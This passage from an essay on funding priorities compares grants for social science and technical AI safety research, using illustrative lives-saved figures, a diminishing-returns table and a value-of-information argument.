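Comparing whole fields hides neglected subjects within them. The Global Priorities Institute describes the economics of catastrophes as a small literature, almost entirely about climate change. It also finds that economists have studied how AI will affect jobs in much more detail than how governments should regulate it or how it will affect political institutions. A grant for one of these neglected subjects might do more than another grant for a popular branch of economics or alignment.

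Researchers can't move between fields as easily as money can. Suppose the sum that saves 2,000 lives through social science is worth 8,900 lives when spent on technical work, and researchers cost the same in both fields. A typical economist would do more good by switching only if she became at least 22% as productive as a typical technical researcher. She would first lose several years to retraining, and many good economists would never become that productive. If the same sum is worth only 1,100 lives in technical work, an AI researcher who would be at least 55% as productive as a typical economist should consider moving to social science.

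An economist can also work on AI without retraining. The Global Priorities Institute suggests studying how to reward AI systems for telling the truth, and how closely to monitor them as people delegate more to them. Her existing skills, which few other people have, are useful for this work.

### When to split the money

Giving a whole grant to one field is usually a better response to uncertainty than splitting it equally. If every dollar does as much good as the last, an equal split saves about 5,450 lives on average, compared with 8,900 if all the money goes to technical work. A funder who leaves out the top value should likewise spend everything on social science. Splitting makes the outcome less variable, but that matters only to a funder who cares about variability itself.

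The case for a mixture comes from diminishing returns. Suppose a foundation has several grants of the same size to give, and each additional grant to a field does less than the one before:

| Grant to the field | Social science | Technical work, all five values | Technical work, without the top value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 8,900 | 1,100 |
| Second | 1,600 | 3,000 | 370 |
| Third | 1,300 | 1,000 | 120 |
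| Fourth | 1,000 | 330 | 40 |

A foundation that accepts all five values should give its first two grants to technical work and its next two to social science. A foundation that leaves out the top value should give its first three to social science and its fourth to technical work. With four grants, both fund a mixture, but they disagree about which field should get the first.

A small donor gives too little to change the returns in either field, so the Global Priorities Institute suggests that she may do the most good by giving all her money to whatever she thinks is best. Splitting can also be wasteful for a larger funder if a project needs a minimum amount to work at all, because half a research team may achieve much less than half of what a full team would.

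Large funders have another reason to pay for some of each: they learn from the results. If a study revealed the true value of *f* before the funder chose, she would pick technical work for the two highest values and social science for the other three. She would save 10,000 lives on average, about 1,100 more than if she chose technical work without the study. No study can reveal *f* exactly, but research on whether safety methods keep working as models become more capable could change how likely she thinks the highest value is, and a change of a few percentage points might reverse her decision.
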